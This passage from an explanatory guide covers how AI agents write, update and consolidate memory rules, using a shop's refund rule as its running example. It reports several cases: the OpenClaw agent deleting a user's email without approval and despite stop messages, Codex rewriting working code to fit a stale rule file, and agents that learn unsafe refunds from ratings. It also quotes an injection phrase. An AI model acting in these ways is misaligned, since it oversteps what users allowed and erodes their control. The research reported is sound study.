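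A success rate measured on the 14 old refunds is therefore weak evidence of how well the refund rule will work on next month's refunds. The shop should set some cases aside while it writes the rule and use them only for the final test. If someone rewrites the rule because it failed one of those cases, that case no longer counts as new, and the next version should be tested on others.

### How BetaMem updates a rule

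Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *BetaMem*, describe a memory system for robots and other agents that act in physical space, and set out an update procedure that combines most of these precautions. The rules in question control the memory itself: what to write down, which original recordings to keep, how to search, when to look at the recordings again, and when to treat information as out of date. The procedure runs as follows:

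1. **Diagnose.** A language model reads the record of a failure and identifies which kind of rule was responsible. If the evidence doesn't support a diagnosis, the procedure ends and the rules stay as they are. For example, if the robot never saw where someone put a key, no memory rule could have helped.
2. **Change only that rule.** The model proposes one or more new versions of the implicated rule and leaves the others alone.
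3. **Replay.** A separate program runs the current rules and each candidate on the same recorded observations and questions, with the same models. These recordings played no part in the proposals.
4. **Check the limits.** A candidate drops out if it breaks the access or deletion rules, exceeds the budgets for storage, calls, text or time, causes too many unsupported changes to the memory, or doesn't reduce the target failure by a set amount.
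5. **Stage.** The candidate with the best answers among those left goes through a canary test.
6. **Publish.** If it passes, it becomes the new version, and the system keeps a link to the old one, a record of the change and the information needed to roll it back.

Leaving aside the access and deletion rules, the selection in steps 4 and 5 is

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_{\theta} Q_\theta \quad \text{subject to} \quad C_\theta \le B,\quad U_\theta \le U_0 + \varepsilon,\quad \Delta_\theta \ge \delta$$

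Here θ is a candidate, Q is the quality of its answers, C is its costs and B is the budgets. U is the number of unsupported changes to the memory, U₀ is that number under the current rules, and ε is the allowed increase. Δ is the improvement on the target failure, and δ is the smallest improvement worth having. If no candidate meets all the conditions, or the best one fails the canary test, the current rules stay in force.

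The system fixes ε, δ and the scoring method before it generates any candidates, so nobody can relax the criteria to favour one of them. The shop could do the same when it replaces version 1 of the refund rule. It might decide in advance that version 2 must get every looked-up charge right, cause no wrong payments in cases that used to work, and add no more than two seconds to a refund. The candidates could include the longer rule with its *Unless* field and "always send the original charge unchanged", which is simpler but would fail the half-refund case.

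Replay is harder for rules about what to keep in memory. If a candidate rule would have deleted a recording, the test has to rebuild the memory from the original observations, in order and without using questions that came later. The shop would face the same problem if it changed which notes its agents save.

The paper's experiments measure how well BetaMem remembers and guides actions, but none of them tests this update procedure. The procedure is also more likely to pass a useless candidate when there are many candidates. If ten useless candidates each had an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, at least one would pass about 40% of the time ($1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$). The canary test gives some protection because it uses new work.

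### How many runs are enough

A model's output varies, so one pass proves little. If an agent makes a mistake in a share p of its runs, the chance of seeing n clean runs in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that n clean runs still allow, at 95% confidence, is the p that makes this chance equal to 5%:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Clean runs, no failures | Failure rate could still be as high as | Wrong refunds in a month with 3,000 |
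|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | About 1,900 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 285 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 30 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 3 |

The 3/n formula is a good shortcut for about 30 runs or more. It assumes that the runs are independent and resemble the real work. Three hundred runs of the same customer message can bound the failure rate only for that message.

Confirming the original failure can take many runs too. Three runs will usually miss a failure that happens in 10% of cases, and the shop needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it.

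To find out whether a rule reduces failures, the shop has to compare two groups of runs, one with the rule and one without. Suppose the true failure rates are p₁ without the rule and p₂ with it, and let p̄ be their average. The number of runs needed in each group is approximately

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size.

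| Failure rate without the rule | With the rule | Runs in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | About 20 |
| 10% | 2% | About 140 |
| 10% | 5% | About 435 |
| 2% | 1% | About 2,300 |

Few teams will run thousands of replays for one rule. Xu spent about $11,000 on model use for the whole study, including roughly $9,000 on evaluation. On the first five benchmarks, an evaluation run cost an average of about $1.53 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $0.11 with GLM-5.3-Flash. At those prices, two groups of 140 runs would cost about $430 with Sol or $31 with Flash. A refund conversation is shorter than most of those tasks, so it should cost less.

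The number of runs needed to detect damage to other work also depends on how large the effect is. Over-refusal as common as in Dai and Wang's test (19.3% of runs) would almost certainly show up at least once in 20 runs, so a small test can rule out damage on that scale. But if the refund rule raised wrongful refusals from 1% to 3% of ordinary conversations, the shop would need roughly 770 runs in each group to detect the change reliably. A steady loss that small is likely to show up only in real use.

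### Testing the refund rule

The refund failure is easy to reproduce, since the agent sent the wrong amount all 14 times. Five replays without the rule and five with it would probably be enough to show an effect. If all five runs without the rule fail and all five with it succeed, chance would produce that split only once in 252 cases. But five successes are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 45%, so they can't show that the rule is reliable enough to use.

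The shop could then do 300 runs with the rule, spread across varied versions of the refund cases, and run its ordinary support tasks with and without the rule. If all 300 pay the right amount, the failure rate for that mix is probably below 1%, which could still mean 30 wrong refunds a month. To lower that limit to one a month, the shop would need about 9,000 runs without an error. This is a strong reason to have the payment check as well. Because the check gives the same answer every time, it needs only one test for each kind of refund, including legitimate ones that it must let through.

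For the canary test, the shop might use the rule for 5% of a month's refunds, or 150 payments. If the rule failed 2% of the time, there would be a 95% chance that at least one of those payments was wrong. To notice the error, the shop would have to check every payment against the approved amount the same day. It can't rely on complaints again, because a customer who receives $4,000 instead of $40 may say nothing. During the test, a person could also approve each payment before it goes out.

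The shop needs a way to undo the last step. In one experiment by Zheng and colleagues, the harness scored 47.3% on unseen tasks after three rounds of training but 0% by the end, and restoring the earlier version would have recovered the loss. The refund rule has no safe version to restore. The earlier version, "multiply refund amounts by 100", can overpay a customer by $3,960, and with no rule at all the agents underpay by $39.60. If version 2 fails, the shop should take away the agents' permission to send refunds and have employees send them until version 3 has passed the same tests.

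## When agents write their own lessons

So far, people have written and corrected the refund rule. They can't do that for everything the shop's agents get wrong. With 3,000 refunds a month, reading each trace for five minutes would take a person 250 hours. A model can read the same traces overnight and write the lessons itself.

Systems that do this mostly follow the same steps:

1. An agent finishes a task, and the harness saves the trace, often with a score or a verdict of success or failure.
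2. The same model or a second one reads the trace and proposes a lesson.
3. The system adds the lesson to the stored ones. It may also merge similar lessons and delete old ones, which researchers call consolidation.
4. Later agents load all the lessons, or only those that match their task.

*Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (2026) treats this as an update to the harness, which amounts to

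$$H_t = e(H_{t-1}, D_t)$$

Here H is the harness, D is the evidence from the runs so far, and e is the procedure that turns evidence into changes. The paper treats writing a useful update and benefiting from one as separate abilities. A strong model could therefore write good lessons that a weaker refund agent fails to use.

### From reflections to self-updating harnesses

In Reflexion (2023), an agent that fails a task writes a short reflection on the attempt and keeps it for later attempts. ExpeL (2023) draws more general insights from both successful and failed runs. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) places two 2025 systems in this line of work. ReasoningBank stores reasoning strategies, and Agentic Context Engineering (ACE) keeps an evolving "playbook" of advice.

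Other researchers let the agent change more than its notes. According to *HarnessX* (2026), early methods edited only the prompt, later ones rearranged the agent's workflow, and the newest can rewrite the whole harness, including its code. AHE, the method that crashed 66 of 80 test runs by changing how its harness inserts reminders, is among the newest. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) doesn't count saving logs or summarising a conversation under fixed rules as self-evolution, because neither revises the harness.

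Some of the 2026 systems include precautions. *HarnessEvolve* (2026) splits the work among four agents. One runs a batch of tasks, and a second picks out the failures. A third groups the errors by cause and proposes changes. The fourth tests the proposals, and the system saves a snapshot of the harness whenever it accepts a change. *Living-Harness Is an Interactive-Agent Evolver* (2026) leaves the model, tools and basic instructions unchanged. It stores records of trigger conditions, failure patterns and recovery actions, which resemble the *When*, *DoNot* and *Instead* fields of the refund rule.

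### ReasoningBank and the problem of luck

ReasoningBank sorts finished runs into successes and failures and gives a model a different instruction for each. For failures, it tells the model to write "concrete, actionable recovery procedures", even if the agent did nothing wrong. The model can return up to three items, each with a title, a description and the lesson. When a later task resembles an old one, the system adds the old task's items to the agent's context.

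Letting agents write their own lessons works badly when a sensible decision fails by chance. Suppose a correct refund fails because the payment service is down for a minute. A model that has to explain the failure might write "offer store credit instead", and later agents would stop sending refunds that would have gone through.

Nakayashiki tested this with 256 invented jobs, such as sending invoices, each with two tools that differed only in reliability. The better tool had worked in 80% to 93% of its past runs and the worse one in 50% to 70%. In a scripted run, an agent chose the better tool and it failed because of a temporary error. Eleven models each wrote a lesson about that run, using ReasoningBank's instruction. In a new session, each model then saw the full log of past runs and its own lesson and chose a tool for the next run. The models chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared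 with 0.4% when they had an irrelevant note instead of the lesson.

The effect was much smaller when the log stated that failures were independent. Without that statement, a recent failure could be a sign of a continuing fault, so switching tools isn't clearly a mistake. The effect also varied widely between models. Six of them, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7, clearly showed it, while the five Claude and GPT models showed little or no effect.

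Adding three sentences to the instruction, telling the model to judge the decision by what the agent knew beforehand, lowered the rate to 7.5%. Using a single instruction for both successes and failures, which also let the model say that nothing needed to change, lowered it to 3.1%. The shop could easily adopt both changes. Its agents may need them more than the test suggests, because they won't always have a reliable log to check a lesson against.

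When the worse tool succeeded by luck, the resulting lesson did no measurable harm of this kind. Success causes more trouble when it is measured wrongly. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) simulated 100 rounds of customer service with an agent that remembered its past conversations and the ratings customers gave. It behaved safely until between rounds 50 and 60, when it granted an unreasonable refund and got a high rating. After that it associated refunds with high ratings, and its unsafe responses to ten test requests rose abruptly.

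That was one simulation with one model. In a broader test, Shao and colleagues gave seven models hand-written histories in which a harmful shortcut had earned good feedback. The models took the unsafe option in 71.8% of cases on average, and never took it without the histories. Telling them to treat memories as references and decide for themselves lowered the figure to 51.4%. The researchers wrote the histories to tempt the models, so these rates don't show how often the problem occurs in practice. The shop can avoid its version of the problem by scoring refunds against the approved amount instead of the customer's rating.

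### Anthropic's dreaming

A lesson from a single conversation also misses patterns that only show up across many. To address this, Anthropic launched a feature of Claude Managed Agents called dreaming on 6 May 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* (2026). As of November it was still a research preview.

Anthropic's *Dreams* describes a process, called a dream, that reads one memory store and the transcripts of up to 100 past sessions. It then writes a new store, merging duplicates, replacing outdated or contradicted entries with the latest value, and adding new insights. This takes a few minutes to a few hours. A company using dreams can specify what a dream should focus on or leave unchanged, but instructions to edit particular lines generally have no effect.

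A dream never changes the original store. The company can inspect the new store and then attach it to future sessions or discard it. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes a choice between automatic updates and review before changes take effect. Automatic updates suit a store of tips about slow tools. For refunds, someone should compare the two stores first, because the latest value may be wrong. If an agent wrote on Friday that the interface takes dollars, a dream might replace Monday's correct note that it takes cents.

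*Memory and dreaming for self-learning agents*, jc-aiwiki's notes on Anthropic's launch talk, describes a demonstration in which agents investigated computer outages, each looking into its own alert. Dreaming revealed that many of the alerts came exactly 60 seconds after a spike in processor use elsewhere, which pointed to a fault in how one system retried failed requests. No agent could have seen this pattern from its own session. Anthropic ran the demonstration itself, so it is evidence that dreaming can find such patterns, but not of how often it does.

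A batch is limited to 100 sessions, so a random one can miss a rare mistake. The shop should choose the sessions instead of sampling at random, starting with those that led to complaints or corrections.

The best-known result comes from Harvey, a legal AI company. Anthropic reports that in Harvey's own tests, the agents' completion rate rose about sixfold with dreaming. Since a rate can't exceed 100%, the agents must have completed at most about 17% of the tasks before. The announcement doesn't give the starting rate, the number of tasks or a comparison with simpler memory, so the shop can learn little from the figure about what to expect.

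### What repeated rewriting loses

In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested several systems that write lessons from past runs, including ACE, which revises its playbook after each interaction, and Agent Workflow Memory, which turns past runs into reusable routines. They compared these two with an agent that had no memory and one that simply had the records of past runs in its context. The table gives the share of tasks solved in ALFWorld, a simulated household, and in AppWorld.

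| Test and model | No memory | ACE | Agent Workflow Memory | Records of past runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, GPT-5.4-Mini | 54% | 79% | 65% | 90% |
| ALFWorld, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79% | 73% | 81% | 92% |
| AppWorld, GPT-5.4-Mini | 52% | 52% | 52% | 59% |
| AppWorld, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68% | 74% | 68% | 66% |

ACE's 25-point gain in the first row is less impressive when compared with the last column. In three of the four rows, the agent did better with the records than with either set of lessons. A company that tests a lesson-writing system only against an agent with no memory would miss this.

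Lessons can also get worse as the system adds to them. On WebShop, a simulated online store, Agent Workflow Memory raised the success rate from 20% to 64% after 8 examples, but after 128 examples the rate was back at 20%. In the clearest test, GPT-5.4 wrote lessons from the correct solutions to 19 visual puzzles that it could already solve without any memory. When it revised its lessons after each solution, it solved only 52.6% of the puzzles after ten rounds. It still solved every puzzle when it wrote the lessons in one pass over all the solutions. The solutions were the same both times, so the repeated revision must have caused the drop.

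Zhang and colleagues then restricted what the model could do to its notes at each update:

| Permitted update | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Only add lessons | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, but not rewrite them | 64.0% |
| Only add lessons, without seeing the earlier ones | 70.0% |
| Keep the records of past runs and write no lessons | 76.6% |

Rewriting tends to remove the conditions under which a lesson applies. The refund rule could lose its *Unless* field if a model merged "convert dollars to cents, unless the figure came from the payment interface" with a note that supplier payments also go in cents. The merged rule might read "always convert payment amounts to cents", which is shorter and seems to cover both notes. An agent following it would then convert a charge that the payment interface had already given in cents, and refund $4,000 instead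 of $40.

The decline also occurs with stronger models. Zhang and colleagues let a coding agent manage its own memory and tested it on 50 puzzles at a time. With Claude Sonnet 5, the agent solved 40% of the puzzles without memory, 58% at its peak with memory and 48% after 400 steps. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, it went from 28% without memory to a peak of 40%, then fell to 18%. The peaks partly reflect luck because each is the best of several scores, but DeepSeek's final score was still lower than its score without memory.

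Keeping everything can fail too. *Hippo* (2026) reports that an agent that kept adding experience without consolidating it eventually did worse than one with no memory. Part of the difference may be that this agent stored failed attempts along with successful ones, while much of the material in the Zhang study came from correct solutions. Zhang and colleagues also accept that records can't pile up forever. They recommend keeping the records as evidence and writing general lessons only occasionally.

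Dosu, a company that sells agent memory, works in a similar way. Its head of product explains in *Agent Memory* (2026) that the company keeps the original records and summarises from all of them each time, because a small detail may prove important only after it has come up several times. The shop could apply this to dreaming, where errors can accumulate if every dream starts from the store the previous one produced. It could occasionally start from an empty store and the saved transcripts instead, and compare the results.

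### Safety that weakens with experience

Shao and colleagues use the term *misevolution* for harmful changes of this kind, in which an agent's self-improvement takes it in a direction nobody intended, without an attacker. In one of their experiments, a coding agent summarised strategies from three rounds of ordinary bug-fixing, none of which involved harmful tasks. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before it had these strategies, and 54.4% with them in its context. The share of harmful requests it carried out rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

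The strategies also made the prompt longer, which could have weakened the agent's safety training by itself. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked for this in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. They gave seven models experience from harmless tasks and tested them on three sets of dangerous requests, and unsafe behaviour increased in all 21 comparisons. In a second experiment, on harmful browser tasks, stored experience raised GPT-4o's rate of unsafe responses from 37% to 51%. Adding the same amount of descriptive detail to its system instructions raised the rate only to 38%, so the content of the lessons was responsible for the increase.

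Zhao and colleagues think the cause is that lessons from successful work are nearly all about how to get things done and rarely include a reason to stop. When the agents could also store their refusals, they became safer but completed fewer harmless tasks, the same trade-off seen with the AgentGuard rules. The models in this study date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be less affected.

Choosing which memories to keep can make this worse. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that a system that keeps whatever improves task performance will gradually drop memories that matter for safety. The shop might have a note telling agents to pass a refund request to a human if the customer wants the money on a different card. That note never helps an agent finish a refund, so a system that rewards finished refunds would give it no credit.

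Better task scores can't reveal this loss, and *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) makes the same point about the field in general. The shop should therefore keep a few cases in which the right action is to refuse or ask, and run them after every dream. If the agent fails one, the shop can rerun that case with an empty memory. In *MemEvoBench* (2026), removing the memory made unsafe responses much rarer, so the comparison can help tell a bad lesson from a weakness in the model.

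### A promise from an agent that deleted email

In February 2026 an agent wrote a rule for itself after an incident that became widely known. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, was using the open-source agent OpenClaw to tidy an email inbox. Yue told it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to", according to a post quoted by Willison (2026). The agent began deleting without approval. Yue sent several messages telling it to stop, then ran to the computer and shut it down.

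The account comes from Yue's own posts and screenshots, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) lists the event as reported by Yue. Yue said the inbox was so large that the harness had to summarise the earlier conversation, and the summary left out the instruction to wait. The same setup had worked for weeks on a small test inbox.

When Yue asked about it afterwards, the agent replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, the agent added that it had saved a hard rule to its memory: show the plan, get explicit approval, then execute. It ended with "It won't happen again."

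The sentence itself won't help the next session, which won't load it, but the saved rule can. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* points out that text in the agent's memory file survives the kind of summarising that removed Yue's instruction. If Yue's explanation is right, the agent saved its lesson where it was less likely to be lost than Yue's instruction had been.

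But the agent's explanation contradicts Yue's. The agent said it remembered the instruction and broke it, while Yue believed the instruction had disappeared. Yue's question repeated the instruction, so the agent's reply isn't evidence that it still had the instruction during the deletions. The cause matters for the fix because a rule that survives summarising would help if the instruction was lost, but an agent that disregarded the instruction could disregard the rule too.

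The new rule about getting approval also doesn't address Yue's failure to stop the agent. Either Yue's messages reached the model and it carried on, or the harness didn't deliver them in time. Commenters told Yue that OpenClaw has a built-in command that responds to a plain "stop". None of the messages in the screenshot matched it exactly.

The rule may not reach every session, either. In January 2026, OpenClaw's *Memory* (2026) told users to load the memory file only in the main private session and never in group chats. The file also changes over time. OpenClaw now has its own form of dreaming. An earlier version of the documentation described it as off by default, but according to OpenClaw's current *Dreaming* page, it runs every night unless the user turns it off.

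Its design avoids some of the damage that Zhang and colleagues measured. A model decides which entries to add, merge or replace, but ordinary code makes the changes, using text from the original notes. The system excludes material from untrusted sources, saves the old file before changing it, and rejects any rewrite that removes more than a quarter of the entries. But that limit applies to each rewrite separately, so five nights of the largest permitted cuts could leave only 24% of the original entries ($0.75^5 \approx 0.24$).

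The system ranks new candidates by signals such as how relevant, frequent and recent they are, but not by severity. A note about a user's favourite restaurant could score higher than a lesson from a serious incident that happened once, if the restaurant comes up more often.

Yue would be safer giving the agent access to read and label email but not delete it. If it has to delete email, the harness could require a person to approve each batch. A fair test of the agent's new rule would need an inbox large enough to trigger summarising, since the problem had never appeared in the small one.

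### Where the shop needs a person

The case for automating the reading of traces is strong. A model can read every trace, compare sessions that no employee would put side by side, and draft a lesson by morning. Waiting also prolongs the harm from mistakes. If nobody had noticed the refund error for another week, the agents would have kept underpaying customers.

The same speed is also a reason to be careful about putting a lesson into effect. A support worker who misunderstands the incident might give bad advice to a few colleagues, but an automatic update with the same mistake can reach every refund agent before anyone has read it.

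Reviewers won't catch every problem, so each lesson should also be tested. In *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, even lessons that people had verified as correct mostly failed to help on new tasks. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) compares an agent's performance with and without each new lesson before storing it. It reports that this comparison can expose harmful lessons, and that narrowing a lesson's scope can sometimes remove the harm and keep the useful part. Reviewers should also see the traces behind each lesson. For example, "offer store credit instead" looks reasonable to a reviewer who doesn't know that the payment service was down for a minute.

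The shop could let its agents write freely in their own notes and run a dream over those notes every week. Tips such as "the order search is slow before 9 a.m., so wait and retry" can take effect automatically. Anything that changes how agents pay, what they may access or when they refuse should first pass the refund and refusal cases, and then a person should approve it. The approved refund rule should stay in its own read-only store, outside the dream's input, so no automatic process can merge it with anything else.

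## What out-of-date rules do

The refund rule is right only while the payment interface takes cents. Suppose that next spring the payment company releases version 4, which takes dollars, and nobody at the shop updates the rule. An agent refunding $40 still multiplies by 100 and sends 4000, so the customer receives $4,000. After 14 such refunds, the shop has paid $56,000 instead of $560. The overpayment of $55,440 is 100 times the original loss of $554.40, and customers are less likely to report it.

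Some refunds would still be right, which makes the error harder to spot. Under the rule's *Unless* field, agents leave a figure unchanged if it came from the payment interface. Version 4 returns a $40 charge as 40, so an agent that looks up the charge correctly sends 40. Only agents that take the figure from somewhere else, such as a support worker's note, overpay.

The shop's other safeguards would fail too if they relied on the same assumption. A check that compares each request with an approved amount of 4000 cents would let 4000 through. It would also block an agent that correctly sent 40, and the error message would describe the request as 40 cents. The replay tests would still pass, because the stand-in for the payment interface counts in cents. To catch the error, the shop needs a check that doesn't depend on its own assumption about the unit, such as comparing approved refunds with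 the money that left its bank account.

With no rule at all, the shop might have been fine. The agents in the original incident sent 40, which is now correct.

### Agents that notice the conflict and follow the rule anyway

Experiments with coding agents suggest that agents often fail to catch an out-of-date rule even when they can see that it no longer matches the facts.

Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, gave agents a written standard and working code that contradicted it. In all 39 trials, the agents followed the standard on every decision where the two conflicted, even when the code's approach was better. For example, they stored money as floating-point numbers, which can introduce rounding errors, although the existing code used whole cents.

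Mohammadi and colleagues then measured the harm done by a wrong standard, with ten trials in each condition. Agents given a correct standard made every contested decision the better way. Agents with no standard and only the code as an example did so 33% of the time, and agents given a wrong standard never did. The researchers conclude that deleting an out-of-date convention file is better than leaving it in place. That holds when all the contested lines in the file are wrong, as in their test, but most real files also contain lines that are still right, which deletion would lose.

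Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, ran a larger test in October. They built 40 small Python projects, each with three to eight working modules, a set of passing tests and a rule file. The code in each project consistently used one set of conventions, and the rule file called for another. For example, the code might report progress through Python's logging system while the file had the line "Use print() for progress messages". The agents had to add a feature that involved four or five such choices, and the request didn't mention conventions. For each of the 16 kinds of choice, the code and the rule file swapped sides in some projects, so a model's own preference, such as for logging, couldn't explain the result.

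Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol attempted every project twice under each of two conditions, for 320 runs in all. In the 160 runs with nothing added, 90.1% of the choices followed the stale file, 4.2% followed the code, and the rest matched neither.

The two agents handled the conflict between CLAUDE.md and the existing code differently. Claude Code pointed it out in its final reply in 79 of its 80 runs, but 86.2% of the choices it made in those runs still followed the file. One reply listed four existing modules whose conventions "go against CLAUDE.md", as if the working code were the mistake. A developer who reads such a reply can correct the file, but by then the new code already uses the wrong convention.

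Codex mentioned the conflict in only 2 of 80 replies. In 60 runs it followed the file without comment, and in the other 20 it rewrote existing code to match the file. Those rewrites removed a median of 198 lines from 9 files. In one project, Codex replaced an enumeration (a fixed set of named values) with plain text constants, and the project's tests could no longer load it. When Xu and Wu restored the original tests after the 20 rewrites, the tests failed in 17 of the 20 runs.

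Choices about money and configuration were partial exceptions, in which Claude Code followed the stale file less than half the time. This is mildly encouraging for the shop. But the money choices were about how a program stores amounts, and Claude Code could read project code that already stored them, whereas a refund agent can't read the payment company's code.

### Why the file wins

Xu and Wu trace the behaviour to three features of coding agents. Rule files often phrase descriptions of the code as commands. For example, "Use print() for progress messages" records how the code looked when somebody wrote the line. When the code changes, the description becomes false, but the line still reads as a command.

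The harness then delivers the file as an instruction. Claude Code places it in a user message, with a preamble stating that the instructions "OVERRIDE any default behavior and you MUST follow them exactly as written". The model sees the existing code only when the agent opens the relevant files, and it arrives as tool output.

Finally, developers train models to rank instructions above tool output. This protects agents from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides text such as "ignore your previous instructions" in a web page or document. As a side effect, an outdated instruction in a rule file also outranks the current code, which the agent reads as tool output.

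The explanation is plausible, and the emphatic preamble can't be the whole cause, because Codex has none and followed the stale file in 93.9% of its choices. But Xu and Wu always delivered the file as an instruction and the code as tool output. To show whether the delivery matters, they would have needed to put the same stale conventions in an ordinary document that the agent had to open, which they didn't do. Agents may find a written sentence easier to follow than a pattern spread over several modules. Mohammadi and colleagues left open whether authority, the form of the text or the reading order decides the outcome.

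If the explanation is right, updating the payment tool's description to say that amounts are in dollars may not prevent incorrect refunds. Xu and Wu cite *Harness-IF* for the finding that coding agents follow rules in project files over rules in tool descriptions. As long as the old refund rule stays in the rule file, the agent has an instruction to multiply by 100.

### A one-sentence remedy

In the other 160 runs, Xu and Wu added one sentence to the user's personal rule file, which the agent loads along with the project's. In that sentence, they instructed the agent to follow the existing code's conventions whenever documentation and code disagree, and to list each inconsistency in its final reply.

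| Result | Claude Code | Claude Code with the sentence | Codex | Codex with the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that followed the code | 7.5% | 94.4% | 0.8% | 88.3% |
| Runs that reported the conflict | 79 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 2 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code | 0 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Runs in which all tests passed | 80 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 63 of 80 | 80 of 80 |

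For both agents combined, the share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%. The remedy takes little effort and works before anyone has found the stale line.

The sentence would be wrong whenever the code is at fault and the rule is right. Xu and Wu tested only projects in which the file was the outdated source, so their study can't show how often the sentence would do harm. Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, give an idea of how often the code is at fault instead. They checked 184 rules about which parts of a program may use which other parts or libraries, all from the rule files of open-source projects. The code already broke 33 of them (18%) on the day they were written, and nearly all of those 33 were still broken when the study ended.

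Many of these rules describe a goal. One project's file told agents not to import MUI, a library of interface components, because the team was "actively removing it". The code had 132 MUI imports when the team wrote the rule and 74 at the end of the study. An agent that followed the existing code would have added more.

Rules that come from incidents are especially likely to be in this position. A company writes such a rule because something it already does is wrong, and the faulty code may remain for a while afterwards. If a coding agent at the shop found an old script that sent 40 for a $40 refund while the interface still took cents, it would copy the script if it followed the sentence.

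The shop could limit the sentence to lines that describe the code, and have agents follow rules that come from incidents but report any conflict. Before actions that are hard to undo, such as payments, the agent should stop and ask. Separating the fact from the instruction would also help. Someone can check the fact "Version 3 of the payment interface takes cents", and the instruction "send refunds in the unit the interface currently takes" stays correct when the unit changes. Nobody has tested this wording, and it works only if the agent can find out the current unit.

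### Amazon's outdated wiki

Out-of-date guidance can also do damage when an agent has to go through a person to act. Amazon's shopping site had several outages in March 2026, and the company and the press gave different accounts of AI's part in them.

According to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, Amazon called a large group of engineers to a "deep dive" into the outages. A briefing note described a "trend of incidents" in recent months, with "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. It also mentioned new uses of generative AI for which safeguards were "not yet fully established". Citing the newspaper's reporting, Roytburg (2026) writes in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that the site had four high-severity incidents in one week, including one that kept shoppers from checkout, account information and prices for six hours.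 Roytburg also reports that the reference to AI-assisted changes disappeared from the document before the meeting.

Amazon published a correction saying that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that one case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had "inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Amazon called the cause unrelated to AI and blamed its systems for letting a user error spread further than it should have. It also denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI, a claim in the headline of Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026). The Financial Times corrected some of its initial assertions, according to Amazon.

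Accounts still differ on how large a part AI played across the incidents. Amazon's own account is the only detailed public one of the wiki incident, and it doesn't identify the outage, the wiki page or the advice. Readers therefore can't assume that the old page caused the six-hour outage.

Even so, Amazon's version describes a failure that the earlier experiments don't cover. The engineer could have rejected the advice, but an answer from an AI tool may leave out the date of its source, whereas a wiki page often shows when it was last edited. The shop has the same weakness if a support worker asks an assistant how to issue a refund by hand and gets "enter the amount in cents". Including the rule's date and the interface version it assumes would give the worker a chance to notice that the rule is out of date.

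Amazon said it had updated its internal guidance. Its statement about the spread of the error also suggests a second fix, which is to limit the damage an out-of-date rule can do. For example, a daily limit on total refunds would have capped the shop's loss even with the old rule in place.

### How common stale guidance is

Estimates of how much guidance is out of date depend heavily on what researchers count. In *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, Treude and Baltes (2026) searched the rule files of 356 public repositories for names of functions, files and other code elements that existed when the rule file was first saved but had since disappeared. They found at least one in 23.0% of the repositories, and the typical affected repository had only one. Of all the references they could verify, 1.27% were stale.

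The 23.0% figure is a rough estimate. One of the researchers inspected 50 of the flagged references and judged 32 to be genuine, so some repositories were probably flagged by mistake. But the method also misses references that developers added in later edits. Treude and Baltes call the figure a "feasibility signal" rather than a precise rate.

Ghimire and Damian checked 41,090 mentions of files and folders in 3,346 projects and estimate that 2.2% were wrong, about the same rate as in the README files that people read. Developers or their agents fixed 61% of the mentions that code changes had made stale, mostly in the same commit. The rest tended to stay, and at the end of the study they had been wrong for a median of 59 days.

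These results are fairly reassuring about file paths, but paths may be the best case. Ghimire and Damian suggest that people keep paths current partly because an agent fails visibly when one is wrong. When an agent follows the stale refund rule, however, the interface accepts 4000 and reports success, so nothing prompts anyone to open the rule file.

Another widely cited figure comes from *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which found that 73.8% of AI configuration files had never changed after the first commit. The study covered 441 private repositories from 27 companies, but only 217 of the repositories had any such files. The figure measures neglect rather than staleness, since a file that nobody has edited can still be correct. Many of the files were also still young, because the history covered about 14 months.

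The same study suggests that neglected files aren't harmful on the whole. In a separate set of open-source projects where agents were the first AI tools, code complexity rose by 27% after teams adopted agents if the project had AI configuration files and by 53% if it had none. Teams that write such files may be more careful in other ways, so the files may not explain the difference. Still, the 73.8% is not a reason to throw old rule files away.

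A rule that is out of date even briefly can affect many sessions. Xu and Wu describe a skill file for agents at Supabase, a database company, that still listed version 18 of the React library for the company's dashboard 13 days after the team had moved to version 19. At 3,000 refunds a month, the shop would handle about 1,300 refunds in 13 days.

### Whether agents notice that a memory is out of date

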